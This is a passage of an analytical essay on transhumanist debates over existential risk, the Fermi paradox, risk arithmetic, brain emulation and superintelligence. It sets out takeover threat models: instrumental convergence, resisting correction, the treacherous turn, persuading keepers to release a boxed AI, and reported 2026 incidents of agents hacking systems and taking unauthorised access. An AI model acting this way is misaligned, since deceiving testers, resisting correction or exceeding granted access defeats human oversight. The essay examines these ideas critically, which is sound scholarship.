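Suppose there are a million violent planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two, and a million calm ones, where it is one in eleven. After eleven periods, about 1,400 violent planets still have inhabitants, compared with about 390,000 calm ones. Of the inhabited planets that have had exactly one eruption, about 540 are violent and 38,600 are calm. So people who find one eruption in eleven periods are about 70 times more likely to live on a calm planet, where the rate they observe is the true one. Their long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, which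 cancels the bias. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post on an online forum, also concludes that the naive estimate is probably fine.

The calculation assumes that violent and calm planets both exist. A danger that comes from the laws of physics would be the same everywhere, and the answer then depends on whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Thomas thinks they may. He imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and would plainly treat our survival as a sign that eruptions are rare. We know the same facts about eruptions as the Martian, so we should draw the same conclusion. This argument is convincing for volcanoes, but less so for a disaster that would destroy Mars too.

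The dispute also affects *Probing the Improbable*. One of its main examples of expert error was the American collider's safety study, which left out the anthropic effect. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this five years after the machine started. If Thomas is right, the error was in their correction. Either way, experts published a flawed argument about the end of the world, which supports the formula.

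### An empty galaxy

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 why, with so many stars, we see no sign of other civilisations. One popular answer is that civilisations destroy themselves, in which case ours may too. In a 2008 essay, Bostrom explained why he hoped the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. Finding life would suggest that it starts easily, which would make it more likely that whatever prevents it from filling the galaxy lies ahead of us.

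Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, traced the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations to the habit of multiplying best guesses. Astronomers estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the fraction of suitable planets where life begins and how long civilisations last. The paper illustrates the problem with a simpler example, in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time.

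The average over all the draws is still 100, because a few draws in which most factors are high give thousands of civilisations. Half the draws give an expected number below about nine. Someone who used only the best guesses would miss how often the product is very small.

The greatest uncertainty in the real equation is how often life begins, which Sandberg and colleagues thought could vary by at least 200 orders of magnitude given present knowledge. Before taking the silence into account, they found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking it into account raises the chance to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe, depending on how thoroughly we think we have looked. They say the result barely changes if the typical rate at which life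 begins is ten billion times higher, which is their answer to the possible criticism that such a wide range almost guarantees a lonely result. Reviving the paradox would require knowing that rate far better than anyone now does.

The silence is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare. It lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of at least seven, but it lowers the estimate of how long civilisations last by a factor of two at most. Bostrom's worry about finding life elsewhere could still be justified, but the silence alone is very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

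People also multiply best guesses to estimate the risk of a disaster that requires several steps, as More did in a 2023 essay on AI. For a single event with independent steps, the product of the average estimates is correct, however uncertain each one is. This differs from the galaxy calculation, where the same unknown factors apply to 100 billion stars at once. But multiplying the averages can give the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose each of two steps has a chance of either 10 or 90 per cent, and we have no idea which. Each average is 50 per cent, so multiplying them gives a 25 per cent chance that both steps happen. But if whatever makes the first step likely also makes the second likely, the right answer is the average of 1 and 81 per cent, which is 41 per cent.

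### Specialists, superforecasters and the public

A later and much more careful study gave lower figures than the 2008 survey, even though it used a looser definition of extinction that counted any fall in the population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They considered nuclear weapons, biological dangers and AI, but nanotechnology, which had ranked joint first in 2008, was no longer a main subject. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent from all causes and 3 per cent from AI. The superforecasters' medians were 1 per cent and about 0.4 per cent, and the 2008 participants had said 19 and 5 per cent.

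Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither group changed the other's views much. So they did not disagree simply because one side had not heard the other's case. The superforecasters have the better record on short-range questions in general, but not on AI. The specialists had given AI systems about a 9 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the superforecasters had given about 2 per cent. AI systems reached it that month. This counts against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would improve, though not directly against their view of how dangerous it is.

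AI researchers have given answers closer to those of 2008. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey puts their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The survey assigned the wordings at random, so no single phrase produced the result. But the format in which people express a probability can change their answers enormously. The researchers behind the tournament also surveyed the public about extinction by 2100, and the median was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages but one in 15 million when they had to complete the phrase "1 in X". Specialists may be harder to sway, but this result is a good reason to distrust any single figure, including the 19 per cent.

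*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such numbers against some critics, who conclude that they have no objective basis and that nobody should use them. It replies that this is a matter of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and people have to work with rough estimates when doing nothing is itself a choice. In 2006, the British government's Stern Review on the economics of climate change had to decide how much weight to give to future costs, and leaving out the chance of extinction would have amounted to assuming it was zero. The review assumed a 0.1 per cent chance each year, or about 9.5 per cent in a century.

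Acting on rough estimates might let someone demand almost anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. In Bostrom's 2009 version of this problem, an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an astronomical reward in return for his wallet. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can promise enough to make the expected value favourable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. That is true, but many of those claims come from surveys like these, so the answer is only as reliable as the surveys.

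Ord and colleagues suggested partly checking a method of estimating risk by seeing whether it gives the right results for smaller, more common disasters. Forecasters are now making predictions that could be used this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, both experts and superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harm event by 2050. By then people will know whether such an event has happened, but they would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster that no one survives.

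## Did they think superintelligent machines would be dangerous?

Bostrom had been working since the 1990s on how AI might cause a catastrophe. In 1998 he argued that a superintelligence would arrange the world to suit whatever values its makers gave it, and in 2002 he ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the sudden causes of extinction. Over the next twelve years he developed these remarks into a full argument, which most later writers on AI risk have either defended or attacked. Kurzweil and More both rejected its central scenario, in which one machine pulls far ahead of everyone else. Sandberg took the danger seriously but thought imperfect safeguards might be enough.

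### The paperclip maker

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned against thinking of a superintelligence as a cleverer person or a better tool. Unlike a tool, a general superintelligence could make its own plans. It also need not share any of the motives that evolution gave people, such as a dislike of being ordered about. A machine whose only goal was to serve humanity would have no desire to rebel, but one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would, even without hating anyone, turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

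Bostrom made the paperclip example famous, but he may not have invented it. According to Mindplex, Sandberg and Yudkowsky both said in the online debate of January 2026 that they might have thought of it first. All three men had been on the extropians' list, where ideas passed around freely, so it may now be impossible to tell who was first. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the same debate, says Yudkowsky claimed the example and described a different version of it. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake when they design the goal, whereas in Yudkowsky's nobody wanted paperclips. The designers lose control of what the machine is maximising, and the thing that satisfies it using the fewest resources happens to be a tiny molecule shaped like a paperclip.

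The difference affects what a careful developer should do. Bostrom's programmers could have avoided disaster by writing a better goal, but Yudkowsky's programmers failed to give the machine the goal they intended. Yudkowsky's version is closer to the situation of today's developers, who mostly train their systems on examples and rewards rather than writing in a goal.

Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. He chose a silly goal to show that a machine could pursue one very intelligently. In an article for the IEET, Steve Fuller suspects that Bostrom's outlook became so cautious because he reasoned from this case, in which everybody dies. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the goal being paperclips.

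He also argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would keep its goal. If its top goal is X, and changing that goal to Y would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. Bostrom found this reassuring about a friendly machine, which would have no reason to stop being friendly. But the argument applies equally to the paperclip maker, which would resist anyone who tried to correct it. So the designers would need to get the goal right the first time, or at least build a machine that accepts correction.

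Bostrom thought that locking up a superintelligence might not help, because even one that could communicate only by text might persuade its keepers to release it. His evidence was thin. In 2002 Yudkowsky had played the part of such a machine in private online conversations and talked two people into letting him out, but he never published the transcripts. Bostrom proposed giving the machine philanthropic values and, where we could not say exactly what we meant, having it work out what we would have wanted after long reflection. The second part is ingenious, but a machine would follow that instruction faithfully only if its designers already knew how to give it a goal.

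### Different goals, similar means

Nine years later, in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the two general claims behind the example. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows a character from Derek Parfit who cares about his future pain unless it will come on a Tuesday. We may call that preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a machine might know exactly what people find morally important and still have no motive to act on it.

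A philosopher who thinks that moral knowledge motivates anyone who fully grasps it might object to the thesis. Bostrom replies that a machine could be very good at planning without having whatever faculty that kind of understanding requires. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford, defended a narrower version of the thesis. He begins *General Purpose Intelligence* by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

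The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and developers don't pick goals at random. They try to build products that people will pay for. The thesis therefore refutes the view that a very intelligent machine must be kind, but it gives us little idea how likely an unkind one is. Bostrom adds that it would be easier to build a machine that calculates digits of pi than one with human values. This would be a good reason for pessimism if programmers had to write the values down. It is less clearly one for systems trained on human writing, which learn a good deal about human values but may not act on them.

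Bostrom's second claim is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will probably pursue them. A machine that no longer exists can't make paperclips, prove theorems or cure diseases, so a machine with any of these goals has a reason to survive. It also has reasons to keep its goal from changing, become more intelligent, improve technology and acquire resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had described similar "basic drives" in 2008. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. His argument requires only that the machine's plan would work better with more resources.

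The thesis has exceptions, several of which Bostrom lists. A machine might change its final goal so that others could trust it, for example by adopting the goal of keeping its promises and letting them check that it had done so. A machine's reason to acquire resources can also be outweighed. If it had to finish a small job by noon, it would gain nothing from taking over a power station, and if people would switch it off for trying, it would have good reason not to. A machine would therefore be dangerous only if more resources would always serve its goal and it had enough power to take them without risk to itself.

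### How one machine might win

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explained how a machine might get that much power. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is far enough ahead to dominate the world completely. Whether any project gets one depends on how long the takeoff (the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence) lasts compared with the gap between rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If the takeoff lasted decades, a four-year lead would not matter much, since several projects would be going through it together. But if it lasted weeks, the leader might finish before the second project had begun. The machine could then use its superior planning and technology to prevent any rival from catching up, and its goal would shape the future regardless of what anyone else wanted.

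Sandberg had considered the same question in 1998 and thought a small group was unlikely to become dominant. The disagreement is mostly about speed, because his reasons (rival groups, early prototypes and a shortage of specialists) are much weaker if the takeoff lasts only weeks.

Bostrom describes a scenario, the "treacherous turn", in which people don't notice the danger in time. A machine with the wrong goal would do best to cooperate while it was weak, since people would otherwise alter it or turn it off. Once it was strong enough, it would no longer need to cooperate. Developers who tested it early would see the same good behaviour as from a safe machine, so they couldn't tell from the tests which kind they had. In a conversation for the World Science Festival, Bostrom cites research showing that leading AI systems can detect when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour. This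 supports the scenario's premise that a machine could tell a test from real use, but it doesn't show that these systems have a hidden long-term goal, which the scenario also requires.

Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could be dangerous. A machine told to make exactly a million paperclips and then stop could never be absolutely certain that it had made a million, so it might go on building better instruments to count them. A machine that stopped once it was 95 per cent sure would avoid this, but he points out that nothing would force it to choose a harmless way of reaching its goal. He is right, but this doesn't show that it is likely to choose a harmful way, because it would have little apparent reason to start by taking over the planet if a small factory would do the job.

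The commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, notes that Bostrom supposes a superintelligence could have final goals that are stable and overwhelming, so that everything it did would serve them. This assumption is the part of his argument that fits present systems least well. In 2003 he allowed that people often have no identifiable top goal, only competing desires that vary with circumstances, and that his reasoning about keeping one's goals need not apply to them. He recommended that designers give machines an explicit top goal so that this reasoning would apply. The companies that later built the leading systems did not do this, so they can't rely on the stability he hoped for in a friendly machine or on his account of how an unfriendly one would behave. But a system without a single fixed goal can still pursue a harmful one for long enough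 to do damage.

### Kurzweil's billion hands

Kurzweil responded to fears of AI in "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence", published in *Time* in December 2014. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had both recently given warnings, and Musk had recommended Bostrom's book. Kurzweil wrote that AI was spreading to one or two billion people through their phones, unlike in films, where a few people fight over a single AI or an AI fights humanity. He expected AI to make almost everyone more capable. Groups of people would still use it to fight each other, as they already did, but he wrote that violence had fallen over the centuries and hoped it would continue to fall. He therefore thought the best way to keep AI safe was to improve human government and institutions.

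Kurzweil had given a deeper reason for this in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He thought that no purely technical safeguard could control a greater intelligence, which would always find a way round it. But he also thought that AI was growing out of our own economy and culture, so it would reflect our values if we took care to practise good ones. He admitted that this was vague. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he took the technical problem more seriously. He distinguished misuse by people from two kinds of failure in the machine. Its makers may specify a goal that differs from what they intended, or it may learn harmful ways of achieving a goal. He also described methods that researchers were trying, such as having AI systems argue against each other while a person judges. He was still optimistic, mainly because he expected us to merge with AI by connecting our brains to it.

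Kurzweil and Bostrom therefore disagree about whether AI will be separate from us. Two objections to Kurzweil's view are hard to answer. First, people can use a system without controlling it. A billion people may have an AI model on their phones, but if they all use models from the same few companies, a flaw in one model can affect millions of conversations at once. Second, Kurzweil expects machines to reach the human level by 2029, but he expects brains to connect to the cloud at some point in the 2030s. Merging can't protect anyone in the years between, and Bostrom's scenario might take only weeks.

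Kurzweil also cited the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA. The field went on to develop with few serious accidents, and it is a good example of scientists governing themselves. But the biologists had first voluntarily stopped the riskiest experiments while they worked out the rules, so someone who wanted to pause AI could cite the same case.

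### Copying a brain instead of designing a mind

Sandberg and Bostrom studied a different way to make a machine as intelligent as a person, by copying a human brain. Their 130-page report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) came out of a workshop they had held in Oxford the year before. They wanted to find out which problems would have to be solved to emulate a brain, and how large those problems were. They did not claim that emulation would happen soon.

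Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning a brain would require a microscope that could distinguish points about 5 nanometres apart within slices about 50 nanometres thick. A human brain of 1.4 litres contains about 10²¹ such points. Software would then have to infer from each connection's shape and chemistry how it behaves, and the finished model would need at least a simple body and surroundings.

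How much computing this requires depends on how much detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for what they called scale separation, a level of detail below which the rest can safely be ignored, much as an engineer can design a bridge without following each atom. They set out eleven levels. For the more relevant ones, they estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time and the earliest year in which a million dollars might buy it:

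| Level | What the model follows | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Which neurons connect, and when each fires | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Proteome | Also the amounts of each protein | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| Single molecules | The random movements of individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

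In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought that the right level was one of the first three. These need amounts of computing power that differ by a factor of ten million, but on the roadmap's assumptions computing would improve by that much in only 25 years. If hardware improves exponentially, even a huge uncertainty about the brain makes a fairly small difference to the date. The first date was too early, though. The American supercomputer Frontier, which cost about $600 million, became the first machine in the official rankings to exceed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022.

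Computing has not been the main obstacle to simulating a brain. Biologists published the wiring of a small roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does, partly because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple spiking model of a fruit fly's brain from its wiring and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding, so a fairly coarse model may be enough for some behaviour. But feeding is much simpler than memory or personality, and a human brain has several hundred thousand times as many neurons as a fly's.

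Emulation appeals on safety grounds because an emulation would start with a human being's motives. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom calls this predictability through inheritance, and warns that uploading or later enhancement could corrupt the motives. In *Superintelligence* he added that we might understand an emulation's abilities better than those of an artificial design, and that the transition might be slower. But he saw two serious drawbacks. First, scientists who learned enough about the brain to emulate it might build "neuromorphic" AI before they built an emulation. Such AI would copy some of the brain's methods without its motives, and might be more dangerous than either an emulation or a carefully designed machine. Second, emulations would probably build artificial superintelligence, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions.

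Some invented figures illustrate the second drawback. Suppose that going straight to artificial superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, while emulation carries a 5 per cent risk but the emulations, being fast and careful, then reduce the later risk from superintelligence to 12 per cent. The total risk with emulation first is 1 − 0.95 × 0.88, or about 16 per cent. If the emulations reduce the later risk only to 16 per cent, the total is slightly over 20 per cent, so developing emulation first does not make disaster less likely.

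Sandberg and Peter Eckersley, a specialist in computer security and privacy, argued in "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" (2013) that emulation would probably be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow, because the first emulations would then be few and would change the world gradually. They also thought that much would depend on computer security, for the emulations' own safety as well as everyone else's. Someone who could steal computing time could run secret copies of a person, and whoever controlled the computer would control the people inside it.

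Yudkowsky trusts almost no method of building AI, but he has some hope for emulation. According to Stellar Moments, he suggested in the 2026 debate that a hundred very cautious uploaded people could modify one member of the group, observe the result, and proceed slowly towards superintelligence. He reasoned that many people start out friendly, and that the others could tell whether a modification had changed that. Sandberg replied that emulation would be slow and expensive, but that AI was helping by making data centres cheaper. He may well be right, but then emulation is likely to arrive after powerful AI rather than instead of it. It could be a safer route only if somebody held AI back in the meantime.

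### Eight conditions or four routes?

In the spring of 2023, Max More argued against a pause in AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Yudkowsky had written that six months was far too little. Cannon (2023), in *AI Apocalypse*, summarises More's reply, "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". More argued that China and Russia would ignore a pause, and that computers would keep improving during it, so AI would leap forward when it ended. However, he opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems and preferred AI built for special purposes to general AI.

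He also doubted that a single AI would dominate. He thought there would probably be many, with conflicting goals, and that they would have reasons to trade with us. He appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 circuits or write 100 reports, and a person can design one circuit or write ten reports. For each report it writes, the AI gives up one circuit, while the person gives up only a tenth of a circuit. If the person trades reports to the AI for half a circuit each, both gain.

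But the principle assumes that neither side can take what the other has. If the AI could seize the land and electricity that support the person and use them to run another copy of itself, it would gain far more than by buying reports. Even with secure property, the person might earn too little to live on. Competition among AIs wouldn't necessarily protect bystanders either. Bostrom's point about verifiable goals suggests that machines might be able to make binding agreements with each other that people couldn't join, because people can't open their minds for inspection.

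More set out his case at greater length that summer in "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". He quoted a list by the writer Rohit Krishnan of conditions that must all hold before AI causes a catastrophe. The AI must have real intelligence and its own goals, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive us. Krishnan's essay, *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, includes a ninth condition, that the AI develops too fast for anyone to correct it. The essay follows the model of the Drake equation and multiplies the probabilities of the conditions, which usually gives a small number when there are many of them.

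The estimated probability of catastrophe is very sensitive to the probabilities given to the eight conditions. Someone who is unsure about each condition and gives it a probability of 50 per cent will get 0.5⁸, or 0.4 per cent, and can conclude that there is almost nothing to worry about. If each condition has a probability of 90 per cent, the result is 43 per cent.

David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists and shares many of More's hopes, replied within days. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objected that More was treating catastrophe as a single chain of events. People could misconfigure an AI or hack it. It could have a design flaw, meet conditions its makers had not expected, or interact badly with other AIs. Any one of these could lead to disaster, so their probabilities add up. If four independent routes each have a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one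 leads to disaster is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent. Adding them gives 20 per cent, which is slightly too high because it counts cases with two disasters twice.

Multiplication and addition both have a place here. To find the probability of one route, we multiply its steps, and to find the total, we combine the routes. But in multiplying we have to use conditional probabilities. The correct formula for three conditions is

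P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and it continues in the same way for eight. We therefore need the chance that an AI is uncontrollable given that it is intelligent, has goals and can act in the world, which is surely higher than the chance that an arbitrary AI is uncontrollable. Suppose that the first condition has a probability of 50 per cent, and that each of the others has a probability of 90 per cent once the earlier ones hold. The product is then 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or about 24 per cent. Each condition might still have looked like an even bet to someone who considered it alone, and that person would have arrived at 0.4 per cent.

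Krishnan assumes the conditions are independent, but he admits that in extreme cases everything becomes correlated. He thinks people will adjust their estimates to allow for this, though most people don't manage to. Some of the conditions also aren't really necessary. An AI needn't improve itself if its developers improve it, or deceive people who aren't watching it, and several uncontrolled AIs could be as bad as one. If each condition has even odds, removing those three raises the result from 0.4 to about 3 per cent. Wood's arithmetic also assumes independence. If one cause, such as a careless industry, lay behind all four routes, they might nearly always happen together, and the total would then be not much more than 5 per cent.

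More answered in a comment under Wood's post. He said that the multiplication had made him uneasy and that he had ended up presenting his own list as obstacles to disaster, without multiplying them. He agreed that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks, but maintained that his approach was mostly right for the specific scenario that Yudkowsky and others were predicting, in which a superintelligence destroys humanity. He should probably have conceded more. Even that one outcome could come about through an accident, a theft or a deliberate release, so its probability is also a sum over several routes.

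Wood and More also disagreed about regulation. Wood wanted regulators to let people learn from failures that cause local harm but to act differently where a failure could be ruinous for everyone. More did not object to caution as such, and denied wanting to rush ahead without safety measures. He wanted courts to hold the creators and users of AI liable for damage, with insurance to cover it, and he opposed a central government department for AI. He argued that such agencies tend to serve the industry or block everything, citing American nuclear regulation. He has a point about agencies. But liability works because a company expects to pay for the harm it causes. It would encourage companies to prevent frequent, minor accidents, which might prevent some larger ones, but the incentive fails for the largest harms because no company could pay for them or be sued after an extinction.

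### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Vita-More discussed all this online without a moderator and did not reach a consensus. In her invitation in *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had described them as four longtime friends with different views and said that the conversation was not meant to produce one.

Yudkowsky's main objection was to opaque systems. Developers train a large neural network until it performs well, but they can't read its goals off its billions of numbers. According to Stellar Moments, More asked whether the danger came from this technology or from any superintelligence, and Yudkowsky answered that any black-box method would have much the same problems. Research into the inner workings of networks did not reassure him. He compared it to playing against an alien whose thoughts you have learned to read but who is cleverer than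 you and still improving. Mindplex's writer, a committed transhumanist, replies that other people are black boxes too. But we can guess fairly well what a stranger will do because people's brains are very similar, and we can't rely on that similarity with a machine.

More asked why AIs with different designs and training should all turn against humanity, and why they would not settle for results that were good enough. Bostrom answers the first question with instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with different goals can still compete for the same resources. His answer to the second is weaker. More also complained that AI systems had become flatterers that praise every question and find support for whatever the user already believes. He did not present this as evidence for Yudkowsky, but it is a mild example of what Yudkowsky fears, because developers produced flatterers unintentionally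 by rewarding answers that people liked, which included flattery.

Vita-More argues on her website that the paperclip example and the black box are weak foundations because they assume rigid goals, leave out the feedback and supervision that shape real systems, and treat a possibility as a certainty. This is fair criticism of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its claim about superintelligence. Bostrom's claim is weaker, so the objection applies less to it. Vita-More prefers "bilateral alignment", in which people also take account of the machines' preferences. That might be a decent way to treat a conscious machine, but it would protect people from a more powerful machine only if the machine had a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

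Sandberg defended layered safeguards, often called the Swiss cheese model because each slice has holes but a stack of slices may have none that go all the way through. He thought messy systems with changeable aims were more like human brains and could be safe enough, even if nobody could prove it. Yudkowsky did not think approximate safety would be enough against a superintelligence, and Sandberg granted that the layers would fail eventually. Those failures would be tolerable only if people could recover from them, and a superintelligent opponent would be looking for the holes.

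Sandberg added an argument from evolution. Natural selection favours only the spread of genes, yet it produced people who compose music and use contraception, and perhaps AI will outgrow its origins with equally good results. But the comparison also gives a reason to worry, because developers are in the position of natural selection, and the AI they make could stop serving the purpose they made it for.

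Events since the debate support parts of both cases. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. This resembles instrumental convergence, because a harmless goal led the agents to take access that nobody had given them. More capable systems did not show more restraint either. The Next Web reported in September that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3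 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The July agents also cooperated where More expected AIs to compete, although they all came from one company and one test. But nothing showed that they had a lasting goal of their own, and they came nowhere near a decisive advantage. People discovered the attack within days, so the failures of Sandberg's layers have so far left time to repair them.

Yudkowsky wanted a treaty against building superintelligence. Vita-More asked him what he would do about a country that built AI anyway. He imagined North Korea defying an agreement between the United States and China, which would then bomb its data centres with conventional weapons. According to Mindplex, he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. In 2002, Bostrom had also accepted preventive force as a last resort. Yudkowsky's example shows how hard this would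 be, because North Korea has nuclear weapons and its government might not treat the bombing as conventional.

Sandberg thought that treaties influence governments more than people suppose. He divided dangers into those that require control from above, such as nuclear weapons, and those that many independent defenders can handle, such as computer viruses, and he placed AI somewhere in between. But he had doubts about inspecting AI, because enriching uranium takes a large plant that satellites can see, whereas AI is becoming more efficient and may eventually need much less hardware.

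Max More counted deaths from ageing among the harms of stopping AI. He also feared that only a global authoritarian regime could stop it, and he regarded such a regime as an existential threat itself. Bostrom's definition supports that view, since a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe. Whether a ban would require such a regime depends largely on Sandberg's question about hardware. As long as the most capable systems need huge data centres and specialised chips, inspectors could watch a few hundred buildings and leave everyone else alone. If a dangerous system could one day run on equipment that anyone can buy, enforcement would mean watching everyone who might buy it, and More's fear would be justified.

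## What did they say about the cost of waiting?

Max More counted deaths from ageing among the harms of stopping AI because he thinks technology could end ageing. Most people regard a death at 85 as sad but unavoidable. Someone who expects a cure for ageing will think many such deaths happen only because the cure came late, and will want a very good reason for any policy that delays it.

### The dragon and the deadline

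Bostrom (2005) told a fairy tale about the cost of waiting in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*. A dragon demands ten thousand old people to eat every day. Over the centuries its demand grows to a hundred thousand, and the king builds a railway to deliver them. His adviser on morality says that being eaten is part of human dignity, in phrases that Bostrom took mostly word for word from real opponents of life extension such as Leon Kass. Engineers then find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, and twelve years later their missile kills it. The king, in tears, asks why they didn't start sooner.

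The dragon stands for ageing, which Bostrom says kills about 70 people a minute. If scientists found a cure in 24 years instead of 25, they would save more people than live in Canada. The story is a good answer to people who accept ageing only out of habit. It is less fair to Kass, since giving his words to a pompous courtier doesn't refute them.

Bostrom's king is cautious, however. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells him that the missile is ready. Firing it at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years, so he orders her to check everything again. Four years of tribute comes to about 146 million lives, so the extra week is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a miss by half a percentage point. People who miss the dragon can build another missile, but people who make a mistake with superintelligence may not get a second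 chance.

Kurzweil expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which research adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. If you have 20 years left and research adds a fifth of a year annually, you will live for 25 years. If it adds 1.2 years annually, your remaining time grows as you get older. Someone who dies just before that point could therefore lose centuries. In 2024 Kurzweil predicted that people who take good care of their health would reach it between 2029 and 2035. Life expectancy at birth in the leading countries rose by only about three months a year for more than a century, and has risen more slowly lately. His prediction depends on AI making medical progress several times faster, but doctors would still need years to find out whether a treatment makes people live longer.

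### Safety before speed

In 2003 Bostrom described a much larger cost of delay, which consists of lives that never begin. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the fact that stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use. He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars, that a computer drawing on one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human mind needs at most 10¹⁷. So the supercluster could support

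10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom puts at about 10²⁹ a second. Readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person can suppose instead that ten billion biological humans live around each star. The loss is then still more than ten trillion lives a second.

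Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, should put making technology safer ahead of speeding it up, even though the cost of waiting seems to favour speed. Suppose that the supercluster will stay usable for T years, that we start settling it after a delay of d years, and that we have a probability p of surviving to do so. The expected value is then proportional to p(T − d). Galaxies last for billions of years, so let T be one billion. Raising p from 99 to 100 per cent is worth as much as ten million years of settlement, and if p starts lower, the same one-point rise justifies a longer delay. This agrees with Bostrom's figure, that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. No policy could plausibly delay technology for nearly that long, so for a utilitarian safety always comes first.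 Maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of an okay outcome, rests on the same reasoning.

According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom used his title phrase to mean what we lose by settling space late, but later writers mostly use it to mean what we would lose by never settling it.

The argument, like Bostrom's arithmetic of 2013, gives possible people as much weight as actual ones, though he thinks it can still hold if the future is discounted somewhat. It also leaves out the danger of waiting. If nuclear war and engineered diseases carry an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and superintelligence would remove those risks, delaying it by a year is worthwhile only if the delay lowers the risk from superintelligence by more than 0.1 percentage points. A utilitarian should then wait only as long as each further year reduces the total existential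 risk.

### If only the living count

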